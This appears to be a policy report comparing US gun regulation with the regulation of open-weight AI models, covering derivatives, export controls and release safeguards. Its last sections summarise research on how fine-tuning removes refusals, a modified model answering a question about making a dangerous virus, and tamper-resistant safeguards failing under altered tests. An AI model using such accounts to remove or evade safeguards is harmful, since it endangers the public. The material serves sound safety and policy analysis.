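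Both totals are rough because they depend on 138 owners. These owners had an average of 3.5 home-made guns each, with a 95% interval from 1.8 to 5.2. Even if the number of owners is right, the total could be from 5.2 million to 15.1 million. One man reported owning 100 such guns, and including him would raise the estimate to 12.8 million.

The survey also asked owners about the last home-made gun they had acquired:

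| | Within the past 24 months (40 owners) | Earlier (91 owners) | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had a background check | 67.2% (48.7 to 81.6) | 45.2% (33.9 to 56.9) | 0.046 |
| Gun has a serial number | 68.9% (51.7 to 82.1) | 53.8% (42.2 to 64.9) | 0.139 |

Both changes are in the direction one would expect if the rule worked, and all of the recent purchases came after it took effect. But 40 people are too few to prove much. If one or two had answered differently, the result for background checks would probably no longer be statistically significant, and the result for serial numbers already isn't. The survey didn't ask whether the seller was a licensed dealer. More than a dozen states have also passed laws on ghost guns, some at about the same time as the federal rule, so any real change could be partly due to those laws.

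Evidence that the rule reduced crime is weaker still. Recoveries of ghost guns grew more slowly after 2021, but the pandemic rise in violence was also ending, and cities were suing Polymer80. In 2023 the company and its founders agreed to pay $5 million to settle a lawsuit by Los Angeles, and the company agreed to stop selling kits without serial numbers in California. Researchers would have to separate these influences before crediting the rule with preventing any shootings. The rule probably did make kits harder to buy without a background check, since it put duties on a small number of businesses that advertised openly.

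### Who makes a derivative?

It is usually clear who legally counts as a gun's maker, because the law treats one part as the gun. A model has no such part, and fine-tuning often changes its weights only slightly. Many people publish just an adapter, a small file of adjustments that works only when combined with the original weights. A law that regulates "models" might not cover adapters, much as a law that regulates guns might not cover unfinished frames.

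Merging and distillation make the question harder. A person can merge two models by averaging their weights, without any training, and the result may combine abilities that neither original model had together. A distilled model may contain none of the original's weights, even though most of its abilities come from the original developer's work.

The European Union has rules for some of these cases. Its AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, roughly whoever develops the model and puts it on the EU market, even free of charge. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a person who modifies someone else's model also becomes a provider, but only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing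 that went into training the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original amount, the threshold is instead a third of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others. A modifier who becomes a provider has to document only the modification.

A worked example shows how high this threshold is. Training takes roughly

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

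where tokens are the words and parts of words in the training text. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text needs about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the threshold for modifying it is 2.1 × 10²⁴.

| Derivative of this model | Operations | A provider under the guidelines? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on 50,000 examples of 1,000 tokens | 2.1 × 10¹⁹ | No |
| Merged with a similar model by averaging | Almost none | No |
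| Trained further on 6 trillion tokens | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| New 7-billion-parameter model, distilled from 100 billion tokens of answers | About 1.8 × 10²², including generating the answers | Not a modification, and probably too small to count as general-purpose |

The fine-tune in the first row uses a hundred-thousandth of the threshold and would cost at most a few hundred dollars in rented computing. If its 50,000 examples made the model much better at carrying out cyberattacks, the model could become far more dangerous, but whoever fine-tuned it would still not count as a provider under the one-third test. The further training in the third row would meet the test even if it only improved the model's Finnish.

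The test makes more sense for the Commission's main purpose, deciding who has to write documentation. Hugging Face counts more than 170,000 derivatives of Qwen alone, and most of their makers could not handle a provider's paperwork. Since the test is only indicative, the Commission could argue that a fine-tune that used little compute had still changed a model's risk significantly. But a hobbyist would have little way of knowing this in advance, and O'Connor objected to a similar problem in the gun rule.

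California nearly adopted a different approach in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Under the bill, a very large model that someone else had fine-tuned for less than $10 million would still have counted as a derivative of the original. The original developer would have had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives created an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. The bill would have covered the cheap, dangerous fine-tunes that the European test does not cover. It would also have given developers a strong reason not to release weights at all, because they would have been answerable for changes made by strangers.

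### A "readily" test for models

A test modelled on the gun rule would be based on how much time, money and skill someone needs to get a dangerous ability out of a given file. It could apply to an adapter as well as a complete model, because what matters is what a user can easily make from the file. Instructions could also count, as they do for gun kits. A developer who published weights together with the data and software for a dangerous fine-tune would be in a worse position than one who published the weights alone.

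The Supreme Court's reasoning would be hard to apply to AI models, though. Gorsuch's argument depended on a pistol kit being plainly meant to become a pistol, and Kimi K3 has no such obvious purpose. Only a specialised derivative does, such as one that its maker advertises for breaking into computers. It is also clear when a gun kit is finished, because the gun fires, whereas a model's ability to do harm is a matter of degree.

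A regulator could make the rule less vague by putting numbers in it. For example, a model might count as dangerous if a competent team with $10,000 and one month could get it past a set score on a specified test. The developer could then find out before release whether the model qualified. These figures would be somewhat arbitrary, as is the threshold of a third of the original computing, but they would at least measure danger. They would need a generous margin because nobody can recall released weights and fine-tuning gets cheaper, whereas the time needed to finish a gun kit will probably fall little in five years.

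Such a test would fit best alongside the European one, since the amount of computing used is a reasonable basis for deciding who writes the documentation. Whoever publishes a derivative with a dangerous ability should be responsible for that ability. The original developer should be responsible only if the ability was cheap to reach at the time of release. Otherwise developers would have to answer for expensive work that they could not have foreseen.

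### Does AI have a kit seller?

About two-thirds of the home-made guns in Fletcher and colleagues' survey came from kits or unfinished frames and receivers, and only 16% were 3D-printed. Most people who made guns at home relied on a company for the hardest part, and a single manufacturer dominated the trade, so the 2022 rule had an obvious target.

The developer of an open-weight model also supplies the hardest part, but gives it away to millions of people who mostly use it for ordinary work. Fine-tuners still need data, software and computing power. Data and software are mostly free and come from many sources, so the remaining suppliers to regulate are companies that rent out computers or fine-tune models for paying customers. A fine-tuning service is the nearest equivalent to Polymer80, since it has an account for each customer and can inspect the training data that customers upload. Like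 checks by hosting companies, a rule for these services would miss small models, which people can often fine-tune on a gaming computer.

US law mostly doesn't regulate people who make guns at home unless they go into business. Applying the same rule to model derivatives would be too lenient, because a single free upload can supply everyone. A duty should therefore apply to anyone who publishes a derivative, even for free, but not to people who fine-tune a model for their own use.

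One part of the 2022 rule could be adapted for model hubs almost directly. A licensed dealer who takes in an unmarked home-made gun must mark it within seven days or before selling it, whichever comes first. A similar rule could require a hub to record a derivative's parent model, its hash and the uploader's account before offering it for download. When an uploader doesn't name the parent, the hub could compare the weights with those of the 1,500 or so mainline models. Complying would take some computing by the hub and a few minutes of the uploader's time. The rule would not cover derivatives that people share privately, much as the dealer's duty doesn't cover a home-made gun that never enters a shop.

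## Printable gun files and published model weights

Design files for 3D-printed guns are the closest thing in firearms law to published model weights, since people can copy both for almost nothing. American courts have heard disputes over gun files for more than a decade, mostly because of Defense Distributed, the Texas company that won the August 2026 ruling against the ghost gun rule.

### From the Liberator to the Supreme Court

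In May 2013 Defense Distributed posted files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol. Within days the State Department told the company to take them down, because posting them might amount to exporting weapons data without a licence. The company complied, but other websites had already copied the files. In 2015 the company sued the department, arguing that the order violated the First Amendment right to free speech.

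The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, refused in 2016 to let the company republish the files while the case continued. The majority reasoned that waiting would harm the company only temporarily, while files put online would stay there even if the company lost. The judges did not decide whether the files were speech. The Supreme Court declined to review the case, according to the docket in Certpool's *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Department of State, et al*. The same reasoning would apply if a court were asked to allow the release of a dangerous model's weights during a lawsuit.

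In June 2018 the government reversed its position and agreed in a settlement to let the company publish. A group of states sued, and on 31 July a federal judge in Seattle blocked the settlement. In 2020 the State Department tried to transfer control of most gun exports, including the files, to the Commerce Department. The states won another injunction, but the Ninth Circuit lifted it because Congress had barred courts from reviewing such decisions. The *Federal Register* (2021) dates the transfer of the files to 26 May 2021.

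New Jersey had meanwhile acted on its own, as Krause (2026) recounts in *Defense Distributed; Second Amendment Foundation, Inc. v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, the latest appeals court ruling. In July 2018 the state's attorney general threatened to sue Defense Distributed if it kept publishing files for New Jersey residents. The company removed the files from its website and, from August to November, mailed them to customers on USB drives and memory cards. In November New Jersey made it a crime to distribute printable gun code to anyone in the state who isn't a registered or licensed gun manufacturer. Defense Distributed resumed online distribution in 2020 but now screens out people abroad and people in New Jersey who lack a federal gun licence.

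The company challenged New Jersey's actions as violations of free speech. After years of argument over whether the case belonged in Texas or New Jersey, the Third Circuit upheld its dismissal on 12 February 2026.

### What the Third Circuit said about code

Earlier courts had given code some First Amendment protection. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, the human-readable form of a program, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read either. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that even machine-readable code can be speech between programmers. But it upheld a law against distributing software that unlocked DVDs, because the law targeted what the software did.

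Judge Krause, writing for the Third Circuit, rejected the comparison with music. She argued that code, unlike a score, can have a purely functional use, performing a task that expresses nothing. She borrowed an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr: robbing a bank isn't speech, though it may be the most instructive way to teach bank robbery. Under her test, people who claim protection must show that the restricted use of the code communicates ideas. A court should look at the type of code, who is sending it to whom, how the recipient will use it and what it is for.

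Defense Distributed lost because its complaint contained too little of this information, and it had turned down a chance to add more. The court therefore never decided whether the gun files were speech. The title of Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* overstates the result, and Everytown had supported New Jersey in the case. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) is more balanced. It argues that technology companies now have a better chance of protection for their code if judges find it expressive enough.

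In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, the company's lawyers, Blackman and Flores (2026), asked the Supreme Court in August to take the case. They argue that judges should consider what code does only when weighing the government's reasons for restricting it, not when deciding whether the First Amendment applies. The Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026) shows that the Court asked New Jersey for a response in September and received it on 25 November. By early December the Court had not decided whether to hear the case. A single justice can request a response, so the request is weak evidence of what the Court will do.

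### Are model weights speech?

No appeals court seems to have ruled on model weights. A developer's lawyers would probably cite *Junger* first. Developers often publish weights alongside a research paper, and other researchers study the files to learn how the model works. Blackman and Flores also stress that gun files do nothing until someone adds software, equipment and judgement. Weight files likewise need software and hardware to run.

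The main argument against protecting model weights as speech is that nobody writes them to communicate an idea. Training sets the numbers automatically, and a programmer can't read ideas in billions of them the way they can in a page of source code. Krause compares functional code to aeronautical charts, which courts have treated as products even though they convey information. Most people who download a model want to run it, much as a pilot wants to use a chart.

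Under Krause's test, the answer would depend on what a law restricts. A law that stopped a laboratory from sharing weights with academics who study them would restrict scientific communication, while one that stopped someone from offering a modified model advertised for breaking into computers would mostly restrict a tool. Krause writes that laws against distributing ransomware are not automatically unconstitutional. A ban on publishing any powerful model would restrict both kinds of use, so the outcome is much harder to predict.

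Even if weights are speech, the government can restrict them for good enough reasons. *Junger* and *Corley* both called for intermediate scrutiny, under which a law must serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. The government must also show that the law would reduce the harm. That would be difficult for a ban on publishing weights if Americans could download an equally capable model from a foreign developer.

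American courts would resist a rule requiring permission before publication more than a penalty afterwards, because they are especially suspicious of licensing speech in advance. In *Bernstein* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel ruled against an export licence requirement for encryption source code, though the court later withdrew the opinion.

New Jersey's wording would also be hard to copy in a law on model weights. The state's law covers files that "may be used" to program a printer to make a gun or gun part. Defense Distributed called that phrase too vague, but Krause disagreed because the law covers only a narrow type of file with one specific function. A law against weights that "may be used" for cyberattacks would lack those limits, since almost any model that can write software might qualify. Legislators would need a measurable threshold, as they would for a "readily" test.

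### What happened to the files

The State Department's order kept the gun files off one website for about five years, but copies continued to circulate elsewhere. Blackman and Flores write that millions of downloads followed the company's own publications in 2012–2013 and 2018. That figure comes from a party with an interest in showing wide circulation, and download counts don't measure how many people printed anything.

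No national count of printed guns recovered by police seems to exist. Printed guns do turn up in serious crimes. Police said the pistol they found on the man accused of killing the insurance executive Brian Thompson in December 2024 was partly printed. But more than a decade after the Liberator appeared, only 16% of home-made guns in the national survey by Fletcher and colleagues were printed.

The low share shows that a file can be freely available without being widely used. The user still has to make the gun, and in the United States buying a gun or a kit has usually been easier. This is less reassuring for model weights, because running a downloaded model takes only software and a suitable computer, which people can rent. The gun files were also public for years before printers became cheap and reliable, and large models will probably get easier to run too.

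### State action against files and printers

California already had a law against giving unlicensed residents code for making guns. In October 2025 Governor Newsom signed AB 1263, which widened liability for people who help others make guns illegally. In February 2026 the state and San Francisco sued the Gatalog Foundation and CTRLPew, accusing them of distributing such code to Californians. CTRLPew has sued San Francisco's city attorney in Florida.

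Gun-rights advocates object that these laws reach far beyond the states that pass them. Edwards (2026), in *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*, points out that someone with a server in Florida or overseas could face criminal charges if a New Jersey resident downloaded a file. The objection is reasonable, especially for a small publisher that can't reliably tell where its visitors are. Yet Defense Distributed did begin screening out New Jersey residents. A state can therefore influence a company elsewhere if the company can be identified and has something to lose, but an anonymous uploader has little reason to comply.

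Other proposals target the printer, including one made early in 2026 by New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, to require 3D printers sold in the state to block the production of guns. Legislators in Washington State and California introduced bills with a similar aim. Colour photocopiers already block copying of many banknotes by recognising a standard pattern on the notes, but gun parts have no such pattern. A printer would have to determine from the shape of a tube or bracket whether it belongs to a gun, and would sometimes block harmless objects and miss dangerous ones. Many printers also run open-source software that their owners can replace, and the rules would not affect printers that people already own.

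San Diego County went one step further back in the supply chain and sued Polymaker, which makes the plastic filament that printers melt, over marketing that the county links to printed guns (Edwards, 2026). A suit over marketing can succeed without any technical test of what a printer is making, but it affects only companies that openly market to people who print guns. Filament is also a poor chokepoint because it is an ordinary material with many suppliers.

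### The export exemption for published files

US export rules normally exempt published information. Under the Commerce Department's rules, technology or software generally counts as published if a company puts it on a public website without restricting who may pass it on. Without this exemption, a professor might need a licence to post a paper that foreigners could read.

15 CFR 734.7(c) makes an exception for guns, keeping software and technology for producing certain firearms, frames or receivers under export control even after someone posts them online. It applies to files "ready for insertion" into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool. International Trade Insights' *After 9th Circuit Mandate, BIS Formally Assumes Jurisdiction Over 3D Printed Firearms* (2021) explains that Commerce treats an unrestricted post as a release to every country in the world, so the publisher needs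 a licence first. No licence exceptions apply. Commerce also reads the rule to cover any type of file that software can process into code capable of producing the gun.

The exception does not ban publication inside the United States. Defense Distributed can send files to Americans if it screens out people abroad, and federal export law doesn't stop one American from giving a file to another within the country. States such as New Jersey restrict that sharing.

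In January 2025 the Commerce Department took the opposite approach to AI. Its rule required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, but exempted published weights. It also exempted closed models that were less powerful than the best open-weight model, since restricting them would achieve little. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule.

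The exemption was sensible for weights that were already public, but it also covered the decision to publish. A developer could have needed a licence to send its weights to one company in Brazil but not to publish them worldwide. The gun exception closes this gap for gun files. A similar exception for AI would have to single out models by what they can do, because a test of whether weights are "ready" to run would cover nearly all published weights.

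The export rules for encryption are a milder precedent. Export controls do not apply to published encryption software if its source code is public and the publisher meets certain conditions, which in some cases include telling the government where the code is. A notification rule for weights would not prevent a release, but it would give officials time to test a model if developers had to notify them a few weeks beforehand.

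### China's draft controls

China has proposed a licensing system that includes open releases. In July 2026, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* reported that officials had discussed limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies* reported that the measures under discussion covered both open-weight and closed models. The plan that followed is less restrictive than these reports suggested.

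On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) describes the targets as the leading models and more advanced agents. The controls would not cover anything already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. Public comments closed on 15 November.

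The draft lists AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code as prohibited, but AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities as only restricted, according to Xinhua's report *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026). It also lists as prohibited models that provide services after training on China's "core data", a legal class of especially sensitive information, as Wallstreetcn reported in *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026).

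Under China's approach, open-sourcing AI technology would qualify for an automatic licence, which a ministry spokesman said would basically let companies export as soon as they file. Deploying a restricted model on servers abroad would also need a licence, which could be automatic if the company used its own overseas cloud. Access through an API, a website or an app would not be covered. The US directive of June 2026 did nearly the reverse. It treated remote access through an API as a controlled release, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). China's approach makes more sense for preventing irreversible spread, because a provider can cut off remote access at any time.

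| Export rule | Putting new files online | Files already public |
|---|---|---|
| US, machine-ready gun files, since 2021 | Licence needed if people abroad can download them | Still controlled |
| US, model weights, January 2025 (rescinded) | No licence | Not controlled |
| China, restricted AI technology, October 2026 draft | Automatic licence | Not controlled |

One part of the plan took effect immediately. Until the final list is in force, companies must register before they transfer ownership of the listed technologies abroad or license them for use there. The form asks for the recipient, destination country, intended use and expected price. These questions suit a patent licence better than a public upload, which has no particular recipient. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites an account linked to state television as saying that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed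 registration for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October. Registration took them at most six days. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was also available for download that week.

Beijing has commercial reasons to keep such releases easy. *Two Loops* (2026), from the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), describes a national strategy of open development and rapid deployment. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that lower prices and improving capabilities have helped make Chinese models more popular abroad. The draft therefore looks more like a registration system, which Beijing could tighten later, than a ban on open weights. The biggest uncertainty is how officials would classify a general-purpose model that is also very good at writing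 malware. If they treated it as malicious-code technology, its developer might be unable to release the weights.

### What a ban on publication can achieve

A ban on publishing weights works best before the first release, when only the developer and perhaps a few partners have them. Few companies can train a leading model, and a government can reach their offices, bank accounts and executives. Gun files are harder to stop at the source because a hobbyist can design one at home. A leak could still defeat a ban on weights, and a US court could strike the ban down under the First Amendment. A ban would also deprive researchers and defenders of a useful model, so it makes sense only when the model poses a serious, demonstrated danger.

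Once weights are released, a ban can remove them from large hubs but not from private disks. The history of the Liberator files suggests that keeping one publisher offline for five years does not make its files scarce. China's decision to leave public technology outside its controls therefore seems right.

If another country allows publication, a national ban helps only to the extent that domestic models are more dangerous than foreign ones. If an American open-weight model would have a harmful ability eight months before any foreign equivalent, a US ban could delay public access to that ability by up to eight months. If a Chinese model with the same ability is already available, the ban delays nothing and mainly sends users to it. Chinese controls would have the same weakness if American developers were free to publish.

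The two governments would need to agree on a common limit to avoid this problem. AsiaOne reports that in September 2026 they set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents with advanced AI. An agreement on all open weights seems very unlikely, given how much China gains from releasing them. A narrower agreement might be possible on the weights of models that can carry out serious cyberattacks with little human help, because both governments would be targets.

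## Easily converted guns and safeguards that fine-tuning removes

Governments that ban the publication of gun files or model weights want to keep the product from the public altogether. They could instead let makers sell the product but require a design that is hard to make more dangerous. Since 2025 four American states have passed such a rule for pistols that people can easily turn into machine guns. Developers of open-weight models have a similar problem, because users can undo the safeguards a model had at release.

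### A small part that makes a machine gun

A machine-gun conversion device, often called a switch, is a small part that makes a semi-automatic gun keep firing while the shooter holds the trigger. Some fit certain pistols and others fit AR-type rifles. A converted gun can fire several hundred rounds a minute (ATF, 2025). Federal law treats the device as a machine gun even when it isn't attached to a gun, so private owners can't lawfully have a new one.

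ATF's *Privately Made Firearms* gives the number of suspected devices that police recovered and submitted for tracing:

| 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 658 | 148 | 1,542 | 2,924 | 5,816 |

ATF calls this a rise of more than 784% since 2019. Measured from 2020, the number grew 39-fold, so the size of the increase depends heavily on the starting year. Police have also become better at recognising the devices, and CBS News reported that ATF added a separate category for them only in 2023. But local figures rose too. Chicago police recovered 81 devices in 2020 and 604 in 2024, according to ATF (2025).

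Governor Ned Lamont's office (2026) says in *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Prohibiting the Sale and Importation of Pistols* that ATF recovered more than 31,000 devices from 2019 to 2023, nearly three times the 11,088 in ATF's tracing data. The larger figure may include seized shipments that nobody submitted for tracing.

Gun-rights advocates reply that converted guns rarely kill anyone. AmmoLand (2026), a gun-rights news site, cites a count of 29 murders known to involve converted guns from 2021 to 2024, or 0.04% of about 80,657 murders. Many cases probably go unrecorded, but even ten times as many would be less than 0.5% of the total. The conversion devices may matter more for the risk to bystanders, since a shooter can hardly aim a pistol that fires 30 rounds in two seconds.

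### From banning the device to regulating the pistol

The federal ban hasn't made switches scarce. ATF told Grassley that foreign companies mass-produce them and sell them cheaply online, sometimes labelled as toys. Authorities seized more than 350 web domains in one investigation. Other people make switches on 3D printers. Police can't shut down all these suppliers, but most of the pistols involved come from a few companies, above all Glock. Everytown (2025) reports that Glock made 24.3% of the guns recovered in crimes in 2024, although this partly reflects how many pistols it sells.

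California's AB 1127, which Governor Newsom signed in October 2025, therefore regulates the pistol. Since 1 July 2026 licensed dealers may not sell a semi-automatic pistol that someone could easily convert with a switch. An analysis from the California Legislature describes fines of up to $1,000 for a first offence and $5,000 for a second. A dealer who commits a third offence loses their licence. California already required manufacturers to have "reasonable controls" on their business, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1127* (2025) explains that these must now include measures to prevent people from installing and using switches.

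California keeps a list of approved handguns, and newer models must have safety features that older ones on the list lack. *AB 1127* makes it easier for companies to comply by including a special provision for listed pistols whose maker changes only the convertible feature. Without it, a company that fixed that feature might have had to add the newer safety features too, and could have decided to fix nothing.

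Glock announced design changes soon after Newsom signed the bill but denied that the law was the reason, according to NRA-ILA (2026), the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association. The timing suggests the law had some influence. It isn't clear that the changes are sufficient. In June the gun and ammunition retailer Target Sports USA (2026) said it was unsettled whether Glock's V-series and Gen 6 pistols satisfied Connecticut's new law.

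### Objections and court rulings

Assemblymember Jesse Gabriel's office reports in *Landmark Legislation Closing DIY Machine Gun Loophole Goes Into Effect* (2026) that New York, Connecticut and Maryland have passed similar laws. Opponents have challenged all three, along with California's AB 1127. In *NSSF Will Challenge Connecticut's Unconstitutional Ban on Popular Striker-Fired Handguns* (The Shooting Wire, 2026), NSSF objects that Connecticut has banned an entire class of lawful handguns that people buy for self-defence. The Justice Department (2026) made much the same argument when it sued California on the day AB 1127 took effect.

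Glock also complains that Connecticut's law is vague. The law covers pistols with a particular trigger part that someone can readily convert by hand or with a common household tool. Glock says that its pistols fall outside this definition, and that the law is unconstitutionally vague if they don't (Law360, *Glock Says Conn. Ban On 'Convertible Pistols' Is Too Vague*). It also says officials gave no clear answer when it asked whether certain pistols were illegal (Law360, *Glock Says Conn. Wouldn't Clarify Convertible Pistol Sale Ban*). This complaint seems fair, because a state that wants a company to fix its product should be able to say when it is fixed.

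Judges have disagreed about the laws so far. In July a federal judge denied the Justice Department's request to block AB 1127 immediately. She pointed out that Californians may keep these pistols, buy old stock from dealers, and buy from private owners through a dealer (Edwards, 2026, *California Glock Ban Won't Be Halted After Judge Denies DOJ Motion*). The Justice Department then asked for an injunction (Knighton, 2026, *DOJ Files for Injunction Against California's Glock Ban*).

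On 30 September, the day before Connecticut's law took effect, Judge Kari Dooley blocked its enforcement while the case continues. In her opinion, quoted in *Federal Court Gives Connecticut Glock Ban The Heave-Ho* (Hutchison, 2026), she wrote that the state couldn't adequately explain why a pistol made that day needed no regulation when an identical one made 24 hours later did. The exemption for existing pistols therefore counted against Connecticut, although a similar exemption had helped California.

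A federal judge has left Maryland's Glock ban in force for now (Edwards, 2026, *Federal Judge Keeps Maryland's Glock Ban in Place for Now*), and Glock filed its own suit against the state in November (Knighton, 2026, *Glock Sues Maryland Over Gun Ban*). New York's ban has faced another challenge since August (Edwards, 2026, *New Lawsuit Filed Against New York's Glock Ban*).

### Suing the manufacturer

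Cities and states have also tried to change the pistol's design through the courts. Chicago sued Glock in March 2024. The same month, a coalition of attorneys general told the company to preserve evidence about conversions, according to the New Jersey Office of the Attorney General's *AG Platkin Leads Coalition Telling Glock to Keep Evidence*. Minnesota and New Jersey filed their own suits that December. The plaintiffs argue that Glock knew how easily people could convert its pistols and chose not to change them. No court seems to have decided yet whether this makes Glock liable.

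The 2005 federal statute that protects gun dealers from most lawsuits also protects manufacturers. It has an exception for defective designs, but if the shooting was a crime, the statute treats the crime as the sole cause of the harm. Most shootings with converted pistols are crimes, so an ordinary design claim would usually fail. Plaintiffs therefore often rely on a different exception, for companies that knowingly break a law on selling or marketing guns. California's duty of "reasonable controls" could be such a law. In 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected Mexico's suit against American gun makers because Mexico had not plausibly alleged that they helped dealers make illegal sales.

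AI developers have no equivalent shield, but it is unclear what they could be liable for. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), writes that there is no precedent on whether it is negligent to release a frontier open-weight model that later enables a large attack. A developer would probably argue, as gun makers do, that the criminal caused the harm. A statute requiring a particular test before release would give courts a much clearer standard than a general duty of care.

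### What the pistol laws could achieve

These laws are too new for anyone to have measured an effect on shootings. California's law has been in force for five months, during which dealers could still sell old stock.

Although millions of convertible pistols are already in private hands, a rule for new sales might not take decades to matter, because crime guns tend to be newer than guns in general. About half of those traced in 2023 had been sold less than three years before police recovered them. If that pattern held and dealers everywhere sold only pistols that were hard to convert, these could make up as many as half of traced pistols within three years. The actual share would be smaller, since most states still allow the old designs and criminals might seek out older pistols. Some would convert AR-type rifles, which the pistol laws don't cover.

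Pressure on a single manufacturer may have worked before. Everytown found that recoveries of ghost guns made from Polymer80's parts fell by 43% after 2022. It credits litigation and regulation, but it took part in the campaign against the company, and violence was falling at the same time.

### Dangerous knowledge that a model never learned

Fine-tuning can weaken the refusals that a developer trained into an open-weight model. Some developers also supply separate filters that check a model's inputs and outputs, but Casper and colleagues note that anyone running the model can trivially disable them. What a user can then do depends on what information the model can provide. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes how a researcher at the nonprofit CivAI asked a modified Chinese model how to make a dangerous virus, and it answered instead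 of refusing, though this doesn't show that the answer would have worked.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model resists fine-tuning better if it never learned the dangerous material. They trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. One learned from all the training text, and others learned from text with information relevant to biological weapons filtered out. The researchers used a list of technical terms to flag suspicious documents, then used a small AI model to decide which to remove. According to Casper and colleagues, the filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training, though it also removed many harmless documents.

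The filtered models scored close to chance on questions about hazardous biology, and the researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models protected by existing methods applied after training.

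That much fine-tuning is still cheap. By the usual formula, it takes

6 × 6.9 billion parameters × 300 million tokens ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

which is about a twentieth of a percent of the original training and would cost at most a few hundred dollars. The main obstacle for an attacker would be assembling that much specialist text and judging its quality. This is reassuring for amateurs but less so for a well-resourced laboratory.

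Filtering also cannot stop a model from using dangerous information it gets after training. When O'Brien and colleagues put such information into the prompt, the filtered models could use it. Many current models can search the web, so a model may look up some of what its developer left out. The experiment also used test questions, which measure knowledge more than the ability to carry out a project, and the models were far smaller than Kimi K3.

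Casper and colleagues conclude from the wider research that filtering works best when a developer removes a whole field of science or engineering. It does not produce durable safeguards against simpler tendencies, such as toxic language, or against knowledge of some very narrow scientific topics. Cybersecurity is particularly difficult because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. A model trained without material on software vulnerabilities would be of little use to someone trying to fix them.

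### Separate modules and resistant safeguards

Some researchers want to keep dangerous knowledge in a part of the model that the developer can remove. In a 2025 paper, Shilov and colleagues trained small models on Wikipedia, directed what the models learned from biology articles into a reserved set of parameters, and then deleted those parameters. Fine-tuning took seven times as many steps to restore the knowledge as it did after a conventional unlearning method. The researchers' method also worked better than filtering the training data when some articles were mislabeled. However, the study used ordinary biology as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and results from small models may not hold for large ones.

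In a July 2026 post, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei pointed to newer research by his company and the AI firm AE Studio on "modular training strategies" as a possible way to make open-weight models safer. The post gives no results, so it is weak evidence that the approach is ready for a frontier model. If the approach works at that scale, a developer could publish the weights without the dangerous module and keep the complete model on its own servers for vetted users. With data filtering, the developer would need two training runs to get the same result.

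Developers can also try to make a safeguard resistant to fine-tuning. In a 2024 paper, Tamirisa and colleagues simulated fine-tuning attempts while training a model and adjusted its weights so that these attempts failed. They reported that the safeguards survived hundreds of fine-tuning steps. Qi and colleagues then re-examined this method and another, and found that small changes to the test could make the protection fail.

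Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make harmful changes "sufficiently onerous". The pistol laws have the same aim. They apply only to guns that people can readily convert, and a skilled machinist could presumably still convert a redesigned pistol. But a pistol's designer has to defeat a known type of device, whereas a model's developer has to plan for data and methods that don't exist yet, so tests against known attacks reveal little about whether a safeguard will withstand new ones.

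### Testing the worst version

Because safeguards may fail, a developer can test what a model could do without them. OpenAI did this before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues at the company fine-tuned the larger model to be as capable as possible in two dangerous areas. For biology, they trained it on tasks relevant to creating threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking challenges. They then compared the fine-tuned model with other models.

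The modified gpt-oss did worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" danger level in both areas. It scored slightly higher in biology than the open-weight models then available but did not substantially advance what such models could do. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. Casper and colleagues add that the study found one form of data filtering ineffective for gpt-oss, which makes it seem less certain that the results of *Deep Ignorance* apply to commercial models.

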